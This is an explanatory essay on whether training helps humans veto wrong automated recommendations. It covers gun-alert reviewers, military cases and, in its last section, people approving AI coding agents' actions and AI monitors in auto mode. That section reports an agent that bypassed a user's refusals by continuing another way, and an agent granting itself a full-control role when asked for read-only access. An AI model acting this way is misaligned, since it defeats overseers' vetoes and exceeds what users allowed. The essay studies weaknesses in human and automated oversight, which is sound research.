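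If that is right, requiring analysts to open a second camera angle before confirming an alert may help less than expected, because an analyst can open the second view and still see the gun they expected. A trainer could instead ask trainees to describe the object before deciding, including its shape, its colour and how the person is holding it. The "camera view" exercise in the Chicago police course worked on a similar principle. A simulator can then score the description separately from the decision, which would show whether a trainee who wrongly accepted an alert had skipped the check, failed to take in the picture, or taken it in and accepted the alert anyway.

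### Whether training can prevent automation bias

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a widely used review, concludes that automation bias affects beginners and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". It adds that simple practice does not overcome complacency, the related habit of monitoring a machine too little. These conclusions seem to rule out the training described here, but Manzey also co-authored the experiments in which exposure to a machine's errors cut trainees' own errors by three quarters.

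The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because preventing a bias means eliminating it, and exposure only made errors rarer. Two of the 44 students who had seen a wrong diagnosis still followed the next one, and two of the 11 who had practised with misses still overlooked a fault.

The kind of training also matters. Instructions worked poorly in the Berlin experiments, as the review would predict. Every student received a warning, and many still followed the aid when it was wrong. Practice with a machine that always works may even make things worse, because each correct answer gives trainees a reason to check less. Error exposure lets trainees experience the machine's failures, which neither a warning nor error-free practice does. In their 2012 paper, Manzey and colleagues cite the review and still recommend that training designers consider giving trainees practical experience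 of failures.

The disagreement also arises partly because training on one type of error may not help with another. A researcher who trained people on misses would conclude that training works if the test also used misses, but that it doesn't if the test used wrong diagnoses. Exposure to one type of machine error can help people catch that type for at least a couple of hours, at least among students doing a laboratory task.

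Lowering people's expectations of a machine is not enough by itself. In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) studied 30 teams that flew a simulated drone and photographed targets. Two members of each team were participants who believed that the third, the pilot, was an autonomous agent. The pilot was a researcher in another room following a script. During the missions, the "agent" sometimes misunderstood messages or made bad decisions.

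One set of teams received trust-calibration training, in which the agent's behaviour during a practice mission lowered their expectations and encouraged them to keep communicating with it when it failed. Their trust held up better over later missions, but they performed no better than teams with control training. Other teams practised with an agent that shared and requested information early, to encourage the humans to do the same. Those teams photographed targets faster and overcame more of the agent's failures.

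The study had about ten teams for each kind of training, so it could have missed a moderate benefit of trust calibration. The teams also had to work around a faulty teammate, not veto its recommendations. But the result agrees with the spacecraft experiments in separating how people feel about a machine from what they do. A trainee who finishes a course with a realistic opinion of the detector may still not know what to look for when it raises an alert.

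### When false alarms teach people to ignore true ones

Training could also expose people to too many errors. An analyst who has practised on hundreds of false alarms might dismiss a real gun. The slides from the National Academies list this "cry wolf" effect under undertrust, in which people trust a machine less than they should and ignore it or turn it off.

*Experimental Investigation of Simultaneous Use of Automation and Alert Systems* (Maehigashi, Miwa and colleagues, 2014) provides evidence that the effect exists. Forty students searched for a target letter on one display while a computer steered a small vehicle along a line on another. When the steering failed, a red frame flashed and the student had to take over. Each student completed three 12-minute trials in varying order. The alert system was perfect in one trial, missed half the failures in another, and in the third caught every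 failure but raised an equal number of false alarms.

Every trial began and ended with a correct alert. Students responded to the first alert at about the same speed in all three trials, but responded to the last significantly more slowly in the trial with false alarms. Because the same students did all three trials, differences between individuals can't explain the result.

People can respond to alerts more slowly without ignoring them. Nearly half the alerts from Dixon and colleagues' false-alarm-prone aid were false, yet students still accepted 93% of the correct ones and seem to have responded mainly by checking the gauge themselves. When overseers can check alerts quickly, many false alarms may lead mostly to more checking. Overseers seem more likely to dismiss alerts wholesale when checking is slow or impossible, though neither experiment tested that.

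People can also be slow to respond to an alert because they trust the system it monitors. In a further experiment, Maehigashi and colleagues found that students who highly trusted the automatic steering were slow to respond to a correct alert about it. An analyst might be slow to act on an alert about a real gun because many earlier alerts were false, or because the school's locked doors have always kept armed people out. More practice with correct alerts would address only the delay caused by earlier false alerts.

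In the same study, distrust did not always stay with the function that failed. When the alert system missed failures, students also trusted the steering less, although the steering had failed no more often than in the trial with perfect alerts. False alarms did not lower trust in the steering. The students rated their trust, whereas Bahner and colleagues recorded what people checked, so the results may not conflict. Still, a trainer shouldn't assume that a deliberate error will affect only the behaviour it was meant to change.

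About half the alerts were false in both of these experiments. The share is far higher in many real monitoring jobs because real problems are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce many more false alerts than true ones.

### How often an alert is right

Suppose that a detector catches 95% of threats and wrongly flags 5% of harmless cases. It sounds as if 95% of its alerts should be right. Whether they are depends on the base rate, the share of cases in which a real threat is present. If p is the base rate, h the share of threats that the machine catches and f the share of harmless cases that it flags, then

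share of alerts that are correct = ph / [ph + (1 − p)f]

The table applies this to 100,000 cases.

| Base rate | Correct alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |

The detector is equally good in every row. In the last row, there are 999 harmless cases for every threat, so even if the detector flags only a small share of the harmless cases, false alerts far outnumber real ones. Threats are even rarer for a school camera.

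An overseer who doubts nearly every alert therefore undertrusts the system in the top row but is well calibrated in the bottom one. Overall accuracy also becomes useless as a training score. At a base rate of one in 1,000, an analyst who vetoed every alert without looking would be right 98% of the time but would dismiss all 95 real threats.

### Weighing the two errors

A good decision therefore depends on the harm each error does as well as on the probability of a threat. Let p now stand for the probability that a particular alert is correct, given everything the overseer knows. Let V be the harm done by a wrong veto and E the harm done by a commission error. Accepting the alert risks an expected harm of (1 − p)E, and vetoing it risks pV. The overseer should accept when the second is larger, which means when

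p > E / (E + V)

The threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally harmful, about 9% if a wrong veto is ten times as harmful, and about 1% if it is 100 times as harmful.

The detector's record supplies only the starting value of p. In the bottom row of the table, the odds that an alert is correct are 95 to 4,995, or about one to 53. Suppose the analyst then sees something in the image that is 20 times as likely to appear when there is a gun as when there isn't. The odds improve to 20 to 53, a probability of about 28%. At that probability, the analyst should veto if the two errors are equally harmful, but accept if a wrong veto is ten times worse than a wrong acceptance. Two analysts who judge the same image equally well could therefore correctly reach opposite decisions if their employers weigh the errors differently.

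The same rule gives the best criterion, c, for an overseer of known sensitivity, provided that the usual bell-curve assumptions hold:

c = (1/d′) × ln[(false alarms / correct alerts) × (E/V)]

Here is what it implies for an analyst with a d′ of 2 who faces the 5,090 alerts in the bottom row.

| Harm of a wrong veto, compared with a commission error | Best criterion (c) | Real threats vetoed, out of 95 | False alarms accepted, out of 4,995 |
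|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | +1.98 | 79 | 7 |
| 10 times | +0.83 | 41 | 170 |
| 50 times | +0.03 | 16 | 760 |
| 100 times | −0.32 | 9 | 1,240 |

An analyst who tries to be right as often as possible ends up in the top row and vetoes most of the real threats. Few schools would want that or 1,240 unnecessary police calls. Only better discrimination reduces both errors. If training raised d′ from 2 to 3 and a wrong veto was 50 times as harmful as an unnecessary police call, the best criterion would let through about 320 false alarms and veto about seven real threats.

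The weights are hard to choose. The harm of a false call depends on what the police are told, since officers who know that the object may be an umbrella are less likely to hurt someone. The harm also grows with repetition, because police who answer hundreds of false calls may start to ignore the centre's reports. An analyst with time to spare can also look again, so the rule applies only when time has run out. These are reasons for the organisation to set the weights in advance and teach them, so that analysts don't have to invent them with seconds to go.

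### The mix of cases in training

If threats were as rare in practice as in the example (1.9% of alerts), 200 practice alerts would contain about four real guns. That is too few to teach trainees what a real gun looks like or to measure how often they wrongly veto a correct alert. An even mix of correct and false alerts provides enough of both and makes it possible to estimate d′.

But an even mix also teaches trainees that half of all alerts are right. Trainees who weigh the two kinds of error equally would learn a criterion near zero. An analyst with a d′ of 2 who kept that criterion at work would accept about 790 of the 4,995 false alarms and veto about 15 of the 95 real threats. That is close to the best policy if a wrong veto is about 50 times as harmful as a commission error, but a bad one if it is only twice as harmful.

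The analyst's criterion will also shift. After weeks of false alarms, the analyst will expect the next alarm to be false too, much as the soldiers' criterion moved with the bias of their target-highlighting aid. This shift moves the analyst up the table, towards vetoing alarms about real guns.

A sensible course would start with an even mix of correct and false alerts and immediate feedback, then move to long runs in which correct alerts are as rare as at work. Trainers should tell trainees when the mix changes, what the real rate is and how the organisation weighs the errors. This sequence is inferred from the arithmetic and the spacecraft experiments, and no trial described here has tested it.

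The arithmetic also shows which cases trainees need to see. The spacecraft aid was nearly always right, so students lacked experience of its errors. A gun detector with the record above is nearly always wrong when it raises an alert. Its analysts get plenty of practice at vetoing but almost none at recognising a real gun, so their training has to supply correct alerts.

Airports use threat image projection to expose screeners to rare events during ordinary work. Software inserts an image of a fictional threat, such as a gun or a bomb, into the X-ray picture of a real passenger's bag. The screener doesn't know which bags contain one. After the screener responds or fails to respond, the software displays a message that the threat was fictional. Screeners see threats more often and get feedback that real bags seldom provide, and managers can estimate how many threats each person catches. Seeing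 threats more often matters because laboratory studies of visual search have repeatedly found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

The inserted images mostly train screeners to find threats, which protects against omission errors and wrong vetoes. If error exposure is as specific as the Berlin results suggest, the images will do little to help screeners reject a machine's false alarms. Screeners who work with an automated explosives detector need that skill too. In one experiment, screeners missed more knives when the detector marked the wrong part of the image than when it made no such mistakes. A false mark can apparently draw attention away from the real threat even if the screener never believes it.

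A gun-alert centre could adapt the method by adding staged alerts that show real guns to its queue. Adding 200 of them to the 5,090 alerts above would raise the share that showed a gun from 1.9% to 5.6%. It would also let the centre estimate the team's rate of wrong vetoes to within about five percentage points. The queue would already contain the false alarms needed to measure commission errors, but someone would have to establish afterwards which alerts were false.

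The staged alerts would carry risks. Analysts who know that most of the guns they see are tests may confirm them without noting where the person is or which way they are walking. Screeners can also learn to recognise the images if the library is too small. The most serious risk is that the centre would have to intercept every confirmed test before it reached the police. If a test got through, armed officers would go to a school to look for someone who wasn't there. If the centre also intercepted a real alert, the software would discard it even though an analyst had correctly confirmed it.

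## What incident reports show about vetoes in practice

An experimental trial usually ends when the participant accepts or rejects the machine's advice, but at work a veto only helps if everyone who might act on the alert learns of the veto in time. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, officials cancelled a false gun alert within about two minutes, but armed police still came.

### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

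Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was eating Doritos with friends outside the school after football practice when Omnilert's software flagged him as possibly holding a gun. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety managers and a police official review the alert and cancel it |
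| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

The principal raised the alarm about 11 minutes after the reviewers had cancelled the alert. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated why, and The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reported its findings. The principal had received the alert by text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to zoom in. Investigators found that someone zooming in on a phone this way could miss the cancellation message. The principal told them that the message went unnoticed until after the police had cleared the school grounds.

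Under the district's rules, trained safety staff either validate an alert, which means notifying the police, or cancel it. Other staff receive alerts only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools, so the principal was not supposed to judge this one. Fifteen people received it, five from the school system and ten from the police. If that count includes the three reviewers, 12 people had an alarming picture and no formal part in deciding what it showed. The cancellation closed the alert in Omnilert's system, but any of them could still phone someone about it.

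The officers were not told that three officials had already looked at the picture and seen no threat. Information also failed to reach the responding officers before the shooting of Tamir Rice.

The district told investigators that principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but the inspector general could not verify this because the district provided no attendance logs. The report found that there had been only a few meetings about the system and no individual training. These findings don't establish whether the principal was trained, and the district had no test results to show whether any training had worked.

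According to The Banner, a company spokesperson blamed the false alert on the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, while the inspector general attributed it to the position and angle of the student's hand. The inspector general also found no bias, reasoning that the software doesn't use race or gender as inputs. That is weaker evidence than a comparison of false-alarm rates, because software can make more mistakes about one group even if race isn't an input. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that race played a part. He also asked whether the principal would have reported a group of white students, which the finding about the software doesn't address.

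### What the lawsuit adds

Allen and the three friends who were with him sued on 17 November 2026. The defendants are Omnilert, the county, its school board and individual school and police officials, according to the case page *Omnilert* from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The complaint alleges that Omnilert's reviewers missed the error before passing the alert to the school system. Matthews reports its claim that the software had put the probability of a gun at 90%. The complaint also says that the principal sent the school's police officer a screenshot without checking whether the alert was still active. In the complaint's account, as reported by Simpson (2026) in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, eight officers, several with guns drawn, then ran towards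 the boys, made them kneel, handcuffed them and searched them. The complaint says that they found nothing and that one officer remarked, "It's the Omnilert."

The students want damages and a court order barring the district from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for checking alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Government Technology reported that the district's superintendent had earlier said the program "did what it was supposed to do" because it sent an alert for people to verify. That defence does not cover the 17 minutes after the first two.

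Training in vetoes would have been most useful to Omnilert's reviewers. If they mistook the picture for a gun, they made a commission error, and practice with images of harmless objects held like weapons might have prevented it. The school system's reviewers didn't need this training, since they rejected the alert quickly and correctly. The principal instead needed to learn to check the alert's status before doing anything else. Trainers could teach this by cancelling a practice alert while the trainee is still enlarging the image.

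A better display might make that drill unnecessary. The inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The app would help only if the word "cancelled" stays visible however far the user zooms in. The other recommendations were to review how many people receive alerts and to train executive staff and police twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators in November 2025.

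The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law proposes further changes to police procedures. The dispatch system would log cancellations automatically, dispatchers would check an alert's status before sending officers, and officers would learn when a call had come from an AI. These measures don't depend on a busy principal noticing a text message. The committee also wants designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. This rule would probably have prevented the Kenwood response. But if reviewers wrongly vetoed an alert about a real gun, a principal who recognised the gun would have to persuade them before calling for help. An exception for anyone who has seen the weapon directly would reduce that risk.

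### Other detectors in schools

The same district soon had another false alarm. Hoodline's *False Alarm at Parkville High School Questions AI Security in Baltimore County* (2025), citing a local television station, reports that police searched the school after an Omnilert alert and found no weapon. Staff moved students during the search. A fruitless search may follow from a careless confirmation or from reasonable caution about a picture that looked like a gun, so it doesn't prove that the decision was bad.

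The AI made the opposite error at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. A 17-year-old shot and killed a classmate, Josselin Corea Escalante, in the cafeteria, then died from a self-inflicted wound. Futurism reports that Omnilert's software, which was connected to the school's cameras, did not recognise the gun. A student injured in the attack has sued the company, alleging that it did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting and distance limit the system. Matthews notes that no court has established this allegation.

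Veto training could not have helped at Antioch, because there was no alert to reject. Whether the case involved a human omission error depends on what people could see. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) counts an error as automation bias only if the person had access to evidence against the machine's output or its silence. If the gun was never visible on a monitored screen, the failure lay in the software, the camera placement, or the school's decision to depend on them.

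Overseers can also lack the evidence they need to check an alert. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tested Wi-AI, a system that looks for concealed weapons by measuring how people and the things they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the system kept confusing weapons with binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. It uses no cameras, so staff who doubt an alert can't look at a picture of the object. Unless a separate camera or a walk-through detector covers the entrance, they can check only by stopping the pupil and searching the bag, which is the intrusion that a veto is meant to prevent.

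The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, but even then most alarms would be false when weapons are rare. It switched the system off. CurvePoint, the developer, says the school was a test site and that the company isn't supporting operational use anywhere. Switching the system off was slower than vetoing an alarm but more effective, since it prevented all later false alarms.

### Patriot missiles and the USS *Vincennes*

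Two military disasters often appear in discussions of automation, and they seem to teach opposite lessons.

| | Patriot batteries, Iraq War, 2003 | USS *Vincennes*, Persian Gulf, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft destroyed | A British Tornado and an American F/A-18 | Iran Air Flight 655 |
| Deaths | 3 aircrew | 290 passengers and crew |
| What the system supplied | A wrong threat classification | Correct flight data and, by some accounts, a correct identification |
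| What the operators did | Accepted the classification | Misread or rejected correct information |

Jovchevski and colleagues, relying on a 2004 paper by the engineer Mary Cummings, write that the Patriot operators followed the system's classification even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. The philosophers distinguish weak automation bias, in which people don't consult the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know about it and follow the machine anyway. The Patriot case looks like the strong kind, but not clearly so, because a crew can know that the system makes mistakes, and have reason to be careful, without knowing that a particular track is a friendly aircraft.

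According to the British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, the Patriot crew had little information and about a minute to decide. Their system indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them, and an electronic query brought no friendly reply. The board found that their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms, and it counted training among the contributory causes. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the US Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the system's software.

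This incident is the strongest case for veto training. The operators had the authority to hold fire and some time to use it, but little practice at doubting the machine. A crew that had trained on false missile tracks might have compared the target's speed and height with those of a real missile, or waited for its path to change. But a habit of waiting would be dangerous if most such tracks were real, so the crew would also have needed practice with correct warnings. Training also would not have fixed the failed identification signal.

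The *Vincennes* case is harder to classify. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system, Aegis, correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. If so, the veto was wrong and lethal. The claim is common in writing about automation, but Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier publication by Kahn and others for it, not the US Navy's investigation.

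That investigation's best-known finding is that the ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The recorded climb was evidence against an attack, but it didn't identify the aircraft, so the finding doesn't show whether Aegis had also labelled it as civilian.

The right training depends on whether the crew rejected the label "airliner" or misread the altitude. If they rejected the label, they needed to learn when to trust the system over their own fears. If they misread the altitude, they hadn't rejected any recommendation and may have believed that the system's data supported their view, so a lesson about trusting the system would not have helped. They would have needed a display that made it unmistakable that the aircraft was climbing, and perhaps a rule that a second person reads the figures aloud before anyone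 fires. The investigation suggested that stress and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major part, which resembles the "looking-but-not-seeing" in the Berlin spacecraft experiments.

Teaching only the Patriot case would probably make trainees more sceptical of machines, while teaching only the *Vincennes* case, as Kahn and colleagues describe it, would make them more trusting. Either course would change how readily trainees veto a recommendation without improving their ability to tell a right classification from a wrong one. Teaching both cases could at least show them that wrongly trusting a machine and wrongly distrusting it can both be fatal.

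### Disputed accounts of target review in Gaza

Israel's armed forces have used an AI system called Lavender to search large databases and list suspected combatants as possible targets. Jovchevski and colleagues, citing 2024 reporting by the journalist Yuval Abraham, write that analysts often approved targets with minimal scrutiny, sometimes spending only a few seconds on each.

Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2024 article by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, think the early accounts of seconds-long decisions were probably wrong. They attribute the way Lavender was used to the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. Both explanations could be partly true, since rules that accept some error may also permit quick approvals. To judge how much each explains, outsiders would need records of how long reviewers spent on each target, what they looked at and how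 often they rejected one.

On either account, training individual reviewers would probably have made little difference. If they had only seconds, even sceptical reviewers couldn't have checked the intelligence behind a name. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that deaths resulting from such errors shouldn't be attributed to automation bias, because a person without time to verify isn't neglecting evidence. They call such cases wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system, which places responsibility on whoever set up the process.

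If commanders instead chose the acceptable level of confidence, they made the decisive judgement before any reviewer saw a name. Suppose they approve every target with a 90% probability of being correct, and these probabilities are accurate. About 100 of every 1,000 approved targets will be wrong even if every reviewer follows the rule. A reviewer could catch some of these errors only with evidence that the system lacked and permission to act on it.

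The number of reviewers also matters. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people using Maven, an American targeting system, achieved results comparable to those of a cell in the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 support staff. Much of the saved work was presumably not review, but an organisation that cuts staff this far and still expects a person to check each recommendation has to decide how many minutes to allow for each check. At 20 minutes a target, 100 targets would take one reviewer more than 33 hours.

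### Vetoes that worked

Incidents become public because something went wrong. When an analyst correctly dismisses an alert or a crew rightly doesn't fire a missile, no lawsuit or inquiry follows. A collection of public incidents therefore can't show how often overseers fail, or whether trained overseers fail less often. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the decisive clue look more obvious than it was at the time.

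The Baltimore County figures are a rare exception. Matthews reports that the inspector general found Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software initially flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the school system over two years required police notification. If both figures cover the same set of flags, fewer than four in every 10,000 required police notification.

The Banner reports that staff received thousands of alerts. Even 2,000 alerts would imply about 50,000 original flags, meaning that monitoring discarded 48,000. Kenwood was one failure in a process that apparently stopped tens of thousands of unnecessary alerts. The lawsuit presents the same data as a false-positive rate above 99%, but some of the alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

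These counts don't measure wrong vetoes. If a reviewer discarded a flag that showed a real gun, no one would notice unless someone later fired the gun or found it. Even if a second team re-examined a sample of 300 discarded flags and found no guns, the true share could still be as high as 1%, which would be 480 guns among 48,000 discarded flags. Staged alerts are a better test of how often reviewers miss a real weapon.

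The counts can even show a failure as a success. Omnilert's system logged the Kenwood alert as correctly vetoed in about two minutes, with no further action needed. The police came anyway, but an auditor would discover this only by comparing the cancelled alerts with the county's emergency call records.

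## Whether the skill carries over to people who oversee AI agents

A gun-alert analyst judges the same kind of picture all day, while the overseer of an AI agent may have to judge any of the actions the agent takes to complete a task, such as running commands, changing files or filling in web forms. No trial appears to have tested simulator-trained people on overseeing an AI agent. The police and military trials tested trainees on shooting tasks or police work, and researchers who study agent overseers have mostly recruited programmers and office workers. The case for or against transfer therefore rests on comparing the two jobs and looking at where agent overseers make mistakes.

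### What an agent's overseer does

Coding agents are the best-studied example. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, long needed its users' permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Refusing permission is a veto in the strict sense. Users can also watch the agent work and interrupt it, which vetoes whatever it was about to do next. They can also review the finished result, but rejecting it works as a veto only if the result has not yet had any effect, for example if the agent's code has not been added to the product.

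For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Some set limits in advance, such as a list of things the agent may never delete, and many planned the task together with the agent. The developers rarely watched the agent work, preferring to give it small jobs that it finished quickly and then check the result. When they caught an agent going wrong, some found that correcting it didn't help, so they had to stop it and start again.

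A year later, for *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. In the survey, which allowed several answers, 69% said that they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, 52% that they check its work at the end, and 40% that they let it run with little monitoring. The two sets of findings are compatible, because a developer can interrupt an agent that is taking unusually long without having watched it closely. A simulator trains people to make quick decisions about live events, and that seems to be a small part of this job.

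### How the job differs from deciding whether to shoot

| | Shoot/don't-shoot task | Overseeing an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | A hand, an object, a movement | A command, a file name, a ticked box, or a step the agent left out |
| Time | From half a second to a few seconds, set by the suspect | Usually as long as the overseer wants, within a work deadline |
| Number of decisions | From one scene to a few hundred trials | Dozens or hundreds of requests a day |
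| Feedback | Usually immediate | Often late or absent |
| Reversibility | A real shot can't be taken back | Anything from a file that is easy to restore to a leaked password |
| Personal danger | A simulated threat to the officer's life | None, though the overseer may fear blame |

The most important difference is probably in the cues. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a small icon, a checkbox or one part of a command can have very large consequences. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and the agent chose a role with full control of the account. That role isn't dangerous in itself, and another task might have required it. The overseer therefore has to compare the action with what the user wanted, which an officer who sees a gun pointed at them doesn't have to do.

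The time pressure also comes from the overseer's own work rather than from a suspect, since a permission request waits until somebody answers it. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a fast tool. Another said that with three hours left to deliver, they would stop reading the code and only test whether it ran.

A wrong veto tends to do less harm with an agent than with a gun alert, because the agent can usually ask again. Suppose a harmful command would take 50 hours to repair, and a one-minute check always catches it. Checking every request then saves time overall if more than one in 3,000 is harmful. The numbers are invented, but the survey respondents seem to reason similarly. About 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and several interviewees cared about whether they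 could undo the action.

The agent may also respond to a veto by looking for another way to finish the task. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether that route was consistent with the refusals. An overseer may therefore need to rule out a whole approach and then check that the agent doesn't return to it, which no shoot/don't-shoot scenario requires.

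### How often people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission requests, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the company was reporting 97%. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect overseer would approve 99.9% of them. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they were willing to disagree with it when the question seemed worth their attention.

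Measuring what users miss requires inserting requests that they should veto. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The company also tested auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones, on the same commands. The published totals imply the following overlap.

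| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. Adding a human check to the automatic one would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. The testers had no training and little reason to care, so the result may not hold for trained or more motivated overseers.

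Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and people may be more careful with their own files than in a test environment. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is more worrying, because long sessions resemble ordinary work. Fatigue or habit could explain it, but careless testers, who click fastest, may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests.

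Anthropic doesn't report how often these testers rejected safe commands. If they accepted 97% of them, as ordinary users do with requests in general, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.8 and their criterion (c) about −1.5. That would mean they were poor at telling dangerous commands from safe ones and accepted nearly everything. A course that changed only the criterion could get them to reject half of the dangerous commands, but they would also reject about 22% of the safe ones. Few developers would tolerate that. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already start in a mode that skips permission requests.

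Giving people more opportunities to veto may not help either. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved or rejected each action, some relied on automated review, and some wrote rules in advance. The rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. People had set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decisions back to them. They themselves approved most of the actions that went too far.

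Users seem to oversee an agent differently as they gain experience. In an Anthropic study of Claude Code, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. Blockchain News adds that this share passes 40% by about 750 sessions, while interruptions rise from about 5% of turns to 9%. Experienced users may have stopped approving each step and instead intervene when something looks wrong. But users may also interrupt because they have changed their minds, and these figures don't show how many interruptions prevented a mistake.

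Humans are also making a smaller share of the decisions. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. Claude Code now returns to manual approval if the second model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Overseers who use auto mode will get fewer approval requests, and those requests will be more suspicious on average. They will get no request for a dangerous action that the second model wrongly allows, so they could discover it only by watching the run or reviewing the result.

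### Checks that miss the error

Reviewing a result gives people more time than answering a permission request, but they still miss a lot. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed the supplied tests, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent flaw, so it passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had really done.

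| Silent flaws only | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the supplied tests | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the flaw | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the flaw | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the flaw, by any route | 10 | 18 |

Nearly every participant checked something. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not expose the mistake, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Five times, participants produced evidence of a flaw but didn't recognise it, much like the Berlin students who opened every reading and missed the contradiction.

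Participants fixed 28% of silent flaws before the feedback and 51% after it. In the second round, their checks were better aimed and they understood the results better, but they were no more likely to make extra checks, so a general increase in suspicion doesn't explain the gain well. But every participant got the feedback, so some of the gain could have come from practice or from discovering that the tasks contained traps, which one participant mentioned.

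A visible failure had much less effect. Participants caught 39% of silent flaws before they had met a visible failure and 40% afterwards. They caught 12 of 24 when the silent flaw came straight after the visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so they are only weak evidence that the effect fades. In the spacecraft experiments, students kept checking closely for two hours after one wrong diagnosis. This may be because they had met an error of the kind they would later need to catch, whereas the programmers' visible failure came with an explanation, so they learned nothing from it about finding a hidden one.

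Participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks in which a silent flaw survived, so high confidence was not a reliable sign that they had fixed the flaws. Beginners fixed 17% of silent flaws, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Similarly, Kahn and colleagues found that knowledge of AI didn't predict who followed wrong advice about aircraft.

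Better displays can raise overseers' confidence without improving their veto decisions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of agents that look things up on the web, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In an early study, an agent had to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. It got the answer wrong in ten of 12 completed attempts, often because it had guessed a child's price that it couldn't find. In the last study, participants judged finished answers, half of them wrong, using either the agent's ordinary record of its steps or a new display that listed the task's requirements, the agent's assumptions and links to the evidence.

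Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%. Readers can find where the gain came from by working out the counts behind the paper's averages.

| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong answer | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Rejected a correct answer | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

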